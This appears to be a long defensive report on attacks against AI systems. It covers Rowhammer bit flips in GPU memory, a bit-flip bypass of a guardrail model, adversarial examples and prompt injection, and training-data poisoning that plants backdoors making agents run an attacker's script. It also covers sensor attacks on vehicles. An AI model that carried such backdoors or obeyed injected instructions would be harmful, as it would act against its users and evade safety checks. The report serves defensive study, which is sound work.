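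Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a flipped bit. The top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1, and the processor multiplies the total by a scaling factor. With a scaling factor of 1/128, the format covers about −1 to 1, and 0.5 is stored as 64, or 01000000. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64, or −0.5 after scaling. At this scale, flipping the top bit always changes the weight by 1, so it can reverse the weight's influence but cannot make it thousands of times larger.

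The difference matters because each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. A weight of 32,768 far outweighs everything else in the sum, so the next layer receives an enormous number almost regardless of the camera image. A weight of −0.5 in place of 0.5 makes one piece of evidence for a cracked bottle count as evidence against one, but the model's other weights still contribute correctly.

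*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, and most large models run on them. The team attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and produced eight flips across four memory banks (blocks of rows that the chip can operate independently). They then tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two hit the top exponent bit, and accuracy fell by 56 to 80 percentage points to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect on accuracy.

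Those figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each with a different weight on the faulty cell. For one of the two harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. In tests on models with 32-bit weights, none of the flips fell on the top exponent bit.

The attack also required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same card, with error correction switched off and a memory manager that gives freed memory straight to the next program that requests it. The memory manager let the attacker release the faulty piece just before the victim's model loaded. Customers of a cloud company may well share a card like this. Strangers can't rent the processor in a car or a packaging machine, but an intruder who gets in through an unpatched inference server or a malicious model file is in much the same position as a cloud customer, with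 a program running on the same hardware.

### From the graphics card to the whole computer

Bit flips that ruin a model are easy to notice. In 2026, three teams instead used flips to take over the computer by attacking the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory and keep programs out of each other's data. The GPU stores these tables in the same memory as everything else. If a flip makes an entry in one of the attacker's page tables point to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit the second table and then reach any address on the card. Each entry also has a setting for whether the address is on the card or in the computer's main memory. By changing this setting, the attacker can try to make the card read and write the operating system's data.

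*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) gained access to all of the host computer's memory in this way, taking about 63 seconds on average after finding a suitable flip. Its tests produced flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards and on none of eight cards from NVIDIA's later Ada generation. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) attacked the directory one level above the page tables. It caused more than 1,100 flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and obtained root access (full administrator control) to the host.

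Both attacks fail if the computer's IOMMU is on. This hardware unit restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the IOMMU is disabled by default in BIOS settings, the options a computer reads when it starts. A manufacturer can check this setting and turn the IOMMU on before shipping.

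*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) obtained root access with the IOMMU on. Even then, the card must be able to write to a few areas of main memory where it exchanges messages with its driver. The paper identifies dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used values from those areas without checking them. In one, the driver copied as many blocks as the message specified into a space that held 16. A message that specified 17 overwrote adjacent data, which let the attacker alter the operating system's record of who was an administrator. This is an ordinary software bug at a trust boundary that the driver's developers overlooked because they assumed that only trusted parts of the card could write those messages.

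On the card itself, the attackers could read a language model's weights and another program's secret encryption keys. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights.

Bit flips can also help an attacker get past a safety filter. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) combined a software flaw with a bit flip in a guardrail model, which screens a language model's traffic for harmful content. The system then produced an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. A guardrail that runs on the same machine as the model it protects shares that machine's weaknesses.

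### Flips that error correction misses

All the attacks on graphics cards described so far work only when error correction is off, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on as the main defence. Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. These cards appear to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in the block flips, the memory controller can identify and repair it. If two flip, it can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips can look like a different, single-bit error, so the controller may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on bad data without warning.

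The defence worked as long as flips were rare. Earlier attacks had mostly activated the rows meant to cause flips no more often than the decoy rows. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to activate them several times as often and still evade the memory's built-in defence. On the A6000, the count rose from 16 flips per gigabyte in the GPUHammer experiments to about 114,000. An A5000 produced more than three times as many. Across four card models, the team found 387 blocks with two flips each and two blocks with three flips each.

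A day of hammering an A6000 with error correction switched on produced about one error an hour that the card detected but could not repair. Each such error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. At the recovery times typical of cloud computers, the card would lose about five and a half hours of service a day.

The researchers also gained root access with error correction on. They found one triple bit flip that error correction did not detect, and the attack using it worked even with the IOMMU on. They could also use some double flips, because the card takes about ten milliseconds to stop a program after detecting the error and the attack needs less than one millisecond, but this version works only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable cells took four days of hammering, which would be hard to hide on a card busy with a production model. The final step took less than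 two minutes.

| Attack | Cards that produced flips | Result | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Ruins another user's model | Off | Makes no difference |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Reads and writes all host memory | Off | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Root access to the host | Off or absent | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Root access to the host | Off | On or off |
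| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Root access to the host (shown on the A6000) | On | Off for double flips, on or off for the triple flip |

GPUThor found no bit flips on the newer cards it tested, or on cards with two other types of memory, GDDR6X and the stacked memory used in large data-centre processors. These cards may have better defences or may need a different attack pattern. The A6000 itself looked fairly resistant in 2025, when 30 hours of hammering produced eight flips.

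### Chips that share one memory

In most embedded devices, the main processor (CPU) and a small GPU sit on one chip and share the same memory, which saves money and avoids copying the model from one memory to another. However, this also lets a program on the CPU hammer the memory from which the GPU reads the model's weights.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used this arrangement to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker than a ruined model because the device still seems to work normally. The researchers first mapped the faulty cells in the target's memory and calculated which weights to place on them. When the model loaded, their program paused it once to move those weights onto the faulty cells, and again to flip the bits just before the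 first image arrived.

The experiments covered three image models, each in an 8-bit and a 32-bit version. On average, 88.9% of images with the trigger received the label the attacker wanted. Accuracy on clean images averaged 86.3%, down from about 92% for the unaltered models. One model lost 11 percentage points, which a manufacturer might notice if it retested the installed device, though few customers would.

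The method for choosing which weights to attack comes from ROBBIN, an earlier project by the same group. Hammering a memory row flips other faulty cells along with the intended ones, and these extra flips often ruined earlier backdoors. Roy and colleagues accounted for every flip that a given chip would produce and searched for the placement of weights that worked best with all of them. Their backdoors succeeded close to 90% of the time on each of three memory chips, with clean accuracy above 83%. Accounting for the extra flips makes the attack more reliable, although the attacker must repeat the work for each device because chips differ.

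BridgeHammer requires an attacker who can already run a program on the device, knows which public model the device uses, can read the model file, and has time to test the memory. The program must also be able to pause the model's process. On Linux, an ordinary program can normally pause only processes under the same user account, and an attacker with that account may have easier options, such as replacing the model file. Running each program under its own account, in keeping with the principle of least privilege, would block the attack as the team carried it out.

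The hardware was also a desktop processor, a 2017 Intel Core i7. Wang and colleagues leave NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are common in robots, to future work. These boards use a different type of memory and different software, so the success rates may not apply to them.

### Side channels and stolen models

BridgeHammer depends on a side channel, an unintended source of information such as the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. To know when to pause the model, the attacking program removes a particular instruction of a shared library from the processor's cache, a small and fast memory. It waits briefly and then times a read of the instruction. If the model's program has just used the instruction, it is back in the cache and the read takes about 44 processor cycles instead of about 214. The attacker learns which stage the model has reached without seeing any of its data.

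Similar measurements can reveal the model itself. The GPUThor paper cites earlier work in which GPU side channels leaked model parameters, and other work that recovered a model's outputs from memory that a program had not cleared.

An attacker with physical access to the device has more options. Banerjee and colleagues note that AI systems outside data centres are open to attacks through power, heat, electromagnetic emissions and lasers, and that an attacker can attach a monitor to the wires between chips. They list these as possibilities, and neither of their two demonstrations used any of them. Some take skill and money. Roy and colleagues point out that a laser attack, for example, requires special equipment and the removal of the chip's casing.

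If a delivery robot stores its model unencrypted, a thief who can read the storage chip can copy the file. Encryption makes this harder, but the device has to hold the key, and the processor has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. The maker can keep the key in a protected part of the processor, so that the thief has to attack the processor itself. Makers will find little about such attacks in the CVE catalogue, which mostly leaves out physical ones.

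The harm from a stolen model goes beyond the cost of training it, because a copy gives an attacker the knowledge that BridgeHammer requires and lets them test deceptive inputs in private. If security depends on keeping the model secret, selling even the first product to an attacker could be enough to compromise that security.

### What each defence costs and covers

Error correction is still worth having. On the A6000, it takes 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the 48 gigabytes, and GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues, reports slowdowns of 3% to 10% in machine-learning tasks. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that left it off by default on cards of this kind. When it is on, single bit flips do no harm, and most double flips stop the card. For a machine that moves, a sudden stop in the AI component is better than a wrong answer, as long as the rest of the machine can reach a safe state without it.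 An attacker can still cause stops on purpose, so the designer has to plan for repeated ones.

Operators can watch the card's count of corrected memory errors, since a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. But on the cards in the GPUThor study, the counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors, and attackers can read it too, which helps them find the faulty cells.

Isolation means keeping the attacker's data physically away from the victim's. NVIDIA's larger processors can divide their memory so that two customers never use the same bank, which stops one from flipping the other's bits. Only NVIDIA could change the driver to keep page tables far from ordinary data and to check every value that arrives from the card. A product maker can turn on the IOMMU, give each device to one customer at a time, and keep unnecessary programs off it. Keeping programs off the device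 protects it most, because every Rowhammer attack described here starts with the attacker's code already running on the machine.

An integrity check compares a fingerprint of the weights in memory with one that the maker computed in advance. Wang and colleagues added such a check just before the model processes its first image, and it can detect the changes that BridgeHammer makes. It took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest model they timed and 206 milliseconds for the largest, which had about 25 megabytes of weights. At that rate, a 10-gigabyte model would take more than a minute, which may be acceptable once at start-up but not before every answer. A single check misses bits that flip later, so a device that runs for months would need to repeat it in the background. Checking only the weights would also have missed GPUBreach's change to the mathematics library, so the fingerprint has to cover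 the code as well.

Trusted execution uses the processor's hardware to protect a program and its data even from the operating system. NVIDIA's version, Confidential Computing, assigns the whole GPU to one protected virtual machine, so other customers' data never shares its memory. This should stop GPUHammer's attack on a neighbour's model, but the GPUBreach paper lists the effect on its own attack as unknown. Encryption, which such systems use to hide data, does not keep bits from flipping. Hardware that checks page tables with a cryptographic code would catch tampering with them, and newer memory standards include counters for how often each row is activated. A manufacturer has to choose chips with these features, because it cannot add them to a finished device.

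One objection is that these attacks have happened only in laboratories. None of the papers reports a criminal using Rowhammer on a GPU. heise online's *GPUBreach* notes that Google paid the researchers $600 for their report, while a serious flaw in Chrome can earn $43,000, and concludes that Google does not consider the danger particularly high. Attackers also have easier routes, and an intruder who can run code through a known flaw in an inference server will seldom want to spend four days hammering memory.

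The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware. Flipped bits disappear when the device restarts and leave no altered file, and an engineer who finds a model giving strange answers will probably just reload it. The attacks have also improved quickly on unchanged hardware. A buyer who judged the A6000 by the eight flips of 2025 would have concluded that error correction was enough, but about a year later it no longer was. Industrial machines stay in service for much longer than that, usually with their original memory.

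## Weaknesses that a learned model adds

A model can run on fully patched software and sound memory chips and still do what an attacker wants. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that separates a cracked bottle from a good one, and other people can read and check it. Training a model instead adjusts its weights, often millions of them, until its outputs match a set of examples, so the rule exists only as the combined effect of those weights. The rule tends to work on inputs that resemble the examples, but an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails or tamper with the examples.

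### Adversarial examples

Let x be an input, such as the list of brightness values in an image, and let f(x) be the label that the model gives it. An adversarial example is an altered input, x + d, for which f(x + d) differs from f(x) even though d changes no value by more than a small limit e. If e is small enough, a person comparing the two images sees no difference.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose the bottling plant's camera supplies a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. That makes 10,000 values, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, and a higher score means that the bottle is more likely to be cracked. With e = 0.01, the attacker can change each pixel by less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker darkens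 every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 times the size of that pixel's weight. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, the total shift is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The usual formula for turning a score into a probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), so a bottle with a 70% predicted probability of being cracked has a score of 0.85. The attack lowers the score to −0.15 and the probability to 46%, so an arm that removes bottles above 50% leaves this one on the belt. A bottle at 97% has a score of about 3.5, and getting it past the arm would take an e of about 0.035, or nine brightness steps, which is still hard to see.

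Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the attacker's. A manufacturer who tests a model on grainy pictures therefore learns little about how the model will behave under attack.

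Modern image models are not linear. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists several explanations that researchers have proposed since Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a neural network behaves almost like a linear model for small changes around any given image. The calculation above would then still apply, with the network's gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute it, which is one reason a stolen model file is valuable. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that networks also rely on faint patterns that people overlook but that help predict the right label. If so, training a model only for accuracy tends to make it use those patterns, and more training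 of the same kind won't remove the weakness.

The arithmetic assumes that the attacker can set every pixel exactly, for instance by intercepting images between the camera and the inference server. An attacker in that position could often falsify the model's answer instead, which is part of Lai and Spring's case for fixing conventional flaws first. But if the attacker alters the image, an engineer who later looks through the stored pictures will find nothing odd. Attackers who can only place objects in front of a camera have less control over the pixels, but cars and robots have to cope with these attacks too.

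### Prompt injection

SQL injection is an earlier database problem much like prompt injection, and programmers found a dependable fix for it. It occurs when a program builds a database query by joining its own command to text from a user. The query might select all orders where the customer's name equals the user's text. A user who types a quotation mark followed by `OR '1'='1` ends the name early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders.

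A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it. The program then sends the name as a value. Even if the name contains a complete SQL command, the database only compares it with the stored names. The database's code enforces this boundary between instructions and data for every possible input.

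Language models have no such boundary. The program joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any outside documents into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes its next token from the whole sequence. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to follow the right part. If an assistant summarises fault reports at a water plant, it may follow an instruction hidden in one of them.

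Parameterised queries do not help when the model writes the query itself. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, describe an example in LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to stored data. LlamaIndex passed the model's SQL straight to the database program SQLite, so an attacker could steer the model into writing an `ATTACH DATABASE` command, which let the attacker create files on the machine (CVE-2024-12911). The developers fixed the flaw with an SQLite feature that checks each operation just before carrying it out. However the model words the query, this check blocks attaching a database but allows ordinary reading. Designs for containing prompt injection also use ordinary code to enforce limits after the model has produced its output.

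Some newer models, called "System One" models, can only choose from a list of options, give a rating or estimate the probability that a statement is true. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026. Such a model cannot write an SQL command, but text in its input can still sway its decision. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied applications built on these models in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, and cite reports of manipulated investment recommendations and distorted assessments of whether code was secure. An attacker who can sway a decision that opens a gate or approves a payment may not need the model to write anything.

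### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also tamper with a model during training. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and manufacturers often fine-tune models on data from contractors or customers. An attacker who adds suitable examples to this data can plant the kind of backdoor that BridgeHammer created with bit flips, without touching the finished device.

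Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the attack gets harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether it does by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

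The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A likely reason is that clean examples seldom contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model has learned about it.

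Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated scheme for leaking data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant.

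In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, for 92.7% of the test prompts the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts. The trigger in those tests was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily turn up in normal work. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

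The most effective documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine repair, without demonstrating the attack. Fake conversations that showed an agent running the command reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. This makes training data harder to filter, because the more effective documents also look more harmless.

At that rate, however, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, and in a single training run the agent ran the script on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore produced gibberish reliably but a harmful command only occasionally. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured the effect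 after much further training. Even a 1.4% rate may be enough for an attacker, because one success is enough to take over a machine.

Fine-tuning an agent took fewer examples but still more than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs meant to give a 4-billion-parameter agent a hidden habit of calling a tool. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. As in the 2025 study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The clean examples helped the attacker by teaching the agent to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

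Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make a failed backdoor attack succeed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. The classifier then labelled only 9.8% of patched digits such as 5 and 8 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data raised this to 60.5%. The classifier almost never gave the label 7 to digits without the patch.

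Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the training data doesn't show which of the two leads to the label 7. The clean examples show the same digits with their proper labels, which leaves the patch as the only explanation. The team saw similar results in language models, where 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone but a strong effect when combined with 100,000 clean examples. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data was added.

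To check one supplier's images for a backdoor, a manufacturer has to train the test model on the full collection, because the backdoor may appear only when those images are combined with the rest. The test also has to include the trigger, which the manufacturer usually does not know.

### How often attacks need the model

Public records of flaws contain few cases in which the model itself is part of the attack. Ma and colleagues started with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a site that pays people who find flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 records about them from three public databases. Five researchers examined how an attacker would exploit each flaw and judged 116 of the records to be related to language models. In 75 of those, an attacker could exploit a flaw in the software built around the model without involving the model. In the other 41, the attack worked only if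 the model produced a certain output or took a certain action.

| Category | What the surrounding program does | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | Runs code or a formula that the model wrote | 20 |
| Generated queries | Sends the model's query to a database | 7 |
| Agent or tool actions | Lets the model choose a privileged action or its details | 7 |
| Output rendering | Displays the model's output as web content without cleaning it | 4 |
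| Output parsing or dispatch | Passes the output to code that acts on it | 3 |

A flaw in Langroid, a toolkit for building language-model agents, belongs to the largest category. An attacker could get its document-search agent to write a malicious expression into a query plan, and Langroid would then run that expression as code (CVE-2025-46725).

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) had a critical severity rating. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far this exceeds the share in other software. Its abstract puts it 15.5 percentage points above the share for flaws in language-model software that do not need the model, and 30.3 points above that for conventional flaws. The body gives 28.8 and 35.1. All four figures show a higher share among the 41, but with so few cases, chance alone could move the 51.2% by about 15 points either way. Selection also affects the share, because rewards encourage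 researchers to look for serious flaws, and Ma and colleagues left out any case with too little evidence that the model was necessary.

The high ratings make sense because nearly half of the programs run code that the model has written. Anyone who can influence the model's input may therefore be able to run commands on the machine. The same model would be far less dangerous in a program that only displayed its answer as plain text.

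Ma and colleagues also report that only 11 of the 1,229 flaws (0.9%) in LLMSCBench, an earlier dataset, needed the model for exploitation, compared with 1.4% in their own collection. The GitHub advisory study found prompt injection far more often, but it did not require the attack to depend on the model. Li and colleagues found 1,359 flaws in 523 applications built on System One models and classed only 35 as failures to separate trusted instructions from outside text or evidence. Sending sensitive data where it should not go was far more common, with 202 cases. However, they assigned each flaw only one main type, and some of the other types also depend on the model's role, such as the 78 cases in which the application let an action go ahead when it should have stopped.

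Flaws that depend on the model therefore look rare but often severe. They are probably less rare than the records suggest, because the databases are built around products with versions and fixes. If a program runs a model's output as code, a maintainer can correct the program and publish an advisory. But if the flaw is only the model's tendency to treat its input as true, there may be no line of code to correct and no fixed version to announce.

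The recorded flaws are also harder for AI agents to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of a repair tool and a language model, counting a repair only if it blocked every version of the attack and kept the program working. On average, the combinations fixed 25.8% of the flaws that need the model, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for other flaws in language-model software. The developers' own repairs were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the other flaws.

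The most common failure was a patch that kept the program working but blocked only part of the attack. Other patches blocked the attack but broke something useful. In the LlamaIndex case, an agent's patch searched the model's SQL for forbidden words, so it also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". The developers instead restricted what the database could do.

The size of the gap depends on the tool. The repair agent OpenHands, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 flaws (54%), close to its 56% on the other language-model flaws. The difference between the two groups also shrank when Ma and colleagues controlled for all the other factors they considered, such as severity and programming language, at the same time. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.2-Codex, so current agents may already have higher success rates.

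### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with help from one of Binance's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's digital wallets searched online for a developer tool and installed a version that attackers had tampered with. The company noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they posed as a fictitious company and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

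On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

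Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. The day after the theft, before Binance had published its account, the security commentator Eric Schiffer warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blamed staff who let AI write their code.

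Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the only new element was the victim's AI tool. The rest was a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model".

Segal's account fits the published sequence of events best. Fake interviews and stolen passwords worked long before language models, and stricter limits on who could run scripts against the signing service might have stopped the theft regardless of what happened on 20 October. Schiffer spoke before the details came out, and the steps Binance described don't fully support the headline about AI-written code.

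The AI tool's role is still unclear. Binance has not said that anyone tricked the model. The attackers may have planted text that made it act against its users, which would be prompt injection. Or they may have used it through the engineer's computer, just as he could, in which case the weakness was the access Binance had given the tool. An ordinary administration program with the same permissions would then have served them just as well, and the theft would not be an example of a flaw that depends on a model. In either case, a company that wants to prevent a repeat has to limit the tool's access, because a better-trained model would not stop an intruder who gives it orders from a legitimate user's machine.

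### Why a learned weakness is hard to patch

A programmer who finds that code lacks a check can add one, and it then applies to every input. When vLLM's developers replace a faulty test in their model loader, customers fix the flaw by installing the new version. The developers' repairs in Ma and colleagues' collection likewise changed the code that handles the model's output and left the model unchanged.

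A weakness in the model itself cannot be fixed by correcting a line of code. The developer can train the model to respond properly to adversarial examples or injected instructions, but this covers only attacks similar to those in the training set. The developer can also put a filter in front of the model, but a filter that learns to recognise attacks from examples has the same kind of weakness as the model. Recent tests have repeatedly shown that defences which stop a fixed set of attacks can fail against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it.

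Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that controls a robot arm, planted by poisoning 1% of the training data. When the trigger was in view, the attack succeeded in 86.4% of trials. After 5,000 more training steps on clean data, it still succeeded in 73.4%. Compressing or blurring the camera images had a similar effect. The robot also became somewhat worse at its normal tasks, so part of this small improvement probably came from it carrying out all movements less well, including the attacker's.

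Other experiments had mixed results. In Souly and colleagues' tests, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the file-path backdoor had little effect right after pretraining. It emerged in the first stage of clean post-training, which taught the model the format it would use as an agent, and the two later stages barely changed it. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on how the attacker planted it, which the defender rarely knows.

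It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked. A reviewer can rerun the original attack on a patched program and read the new code to see why the attack fails. A backdoored model, however, passes normal tests both before and after the repair. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks, so a manufacturer who did not already know the trigger would have had no reason to suspect them.

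Retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the attack, so a bottling plant that retrains its model to resist one kind of altered image has to check again that the model finds ordinary cracks. The most reliable way to remove a backdoor is to go back to a version from before the poisoned data was added and train again without that data. This works only if the maker kept the old version and recorded which data went into each later one.

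## AI components in vehicles, robots and medical devices

Researchers use the term embodied AI for systems in which a learned model controls a machine that moves through the world. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, explains that physical forces can make an error worse before the software corrects it. A car at 60 km/h also cannot pause as easily as a bottling plant, where staff who no longer trust the model can stop the belt and inspect bottles by hand while they retrain it.

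As at the bottling plant, anyone nearby can put data into such a machine, for example by holding up a sign to a camera or shining a laser at a distance sensor. The machine also has little time to check what it receives. The drone autopilot PX4 runs its low-level controls every 2.5 milliseconds, according to *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). In the BridgeHammer study, checking the weights of a 25-megabyte model took 206 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.4 metres.

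An attacker who opens a machine's case can gain another way to access its systems. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found exposed debugging connectors in the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Machines differ in how much computing power they have left for defences. The G1's movement program uses about one and a half of the robot's eight processor cores, and the team also ran an AI hacking agent on the same chip. A small drone would usually have less spare computing power.

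### How an error travels from a sensor to the brakes

In a typical self-driving car, perception software finds objects in camera images and in scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tracking software links these detections over time, and prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software then chooses a path and speed, and control software converts them into steering, throttle and braking. Zhang and colleagues traced how errors pass through these stages.

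| Stage | How it can absorb an error | How it can amplify an error |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensors | The camera still detects an object that is missing from the lidar data | The false sensor outweighs the others |
| Tracking | It bridges a few missed detections | It keeps a false object alive, or drops a real one whose label changes |
| Prediction | Some software smooths each path first and ignores slow objects | It extends a small position error into a future collision |
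| Planning | The error has no bearing on the car's route | A false object near the route causes hard braking |
| Control | Fixed rules overrule an implausible command | It carries out any wrong plan that the rules allow |

An attacker can make a car brake hard for no reason by shining laser pulses at its lidar so that it detects a vehicle that isn't there. Faking a vehicle just ahead is difficult with recent lidars, because a nearby object produces a dense cluster of points that the attacker has to match. It is easier to fake a vehicle farther away and move it steadily towards the car's lane. The tracker registers it as a real object, the prediction module extends its path into the space ahead of the car, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The attacker has to keep this up over many scans, because tracking and filtering tend to remove brief errors.

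Zhang and colleagues also tested some of these effects on recorded driving data. They changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car along with its history, and the new "motorcycle" had too little history for the software to predict its movement. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. The team inserted these errors in software, so the tests show what a successful sensor attack could cause, but not how often one would succeed.

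Researchers seldom test attacks against the whole chain. The review covers 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the car's own position), but researchers had tested only four of them on a system that combined several sensors.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They used the weights of each program's vision model to design patterned patches for the road. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three programs, but on one only after the team corrected the patch's colours for the simulator's lighting.

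Patches meant to steer the car failed. In one test, the model's proposed path swung left towards the opposing lane, but the car stayed in its own. Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, correct for this by steering towards the next satellite-navigation target when the model's path points too far from it. With this correction switched off, TCP left its lane but NEAT still did not, probably because of the controller that turns its path into steering commands.

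The rule requires few resources and no knowledge of the attack, but it covers only direction. A similar rule against unexpected stops would be dangerous, because vehicles sometimes need to stop unexpectedly for pedestrians. The rule also relies on the satellite signal, which the attacker in this experiment could not change.

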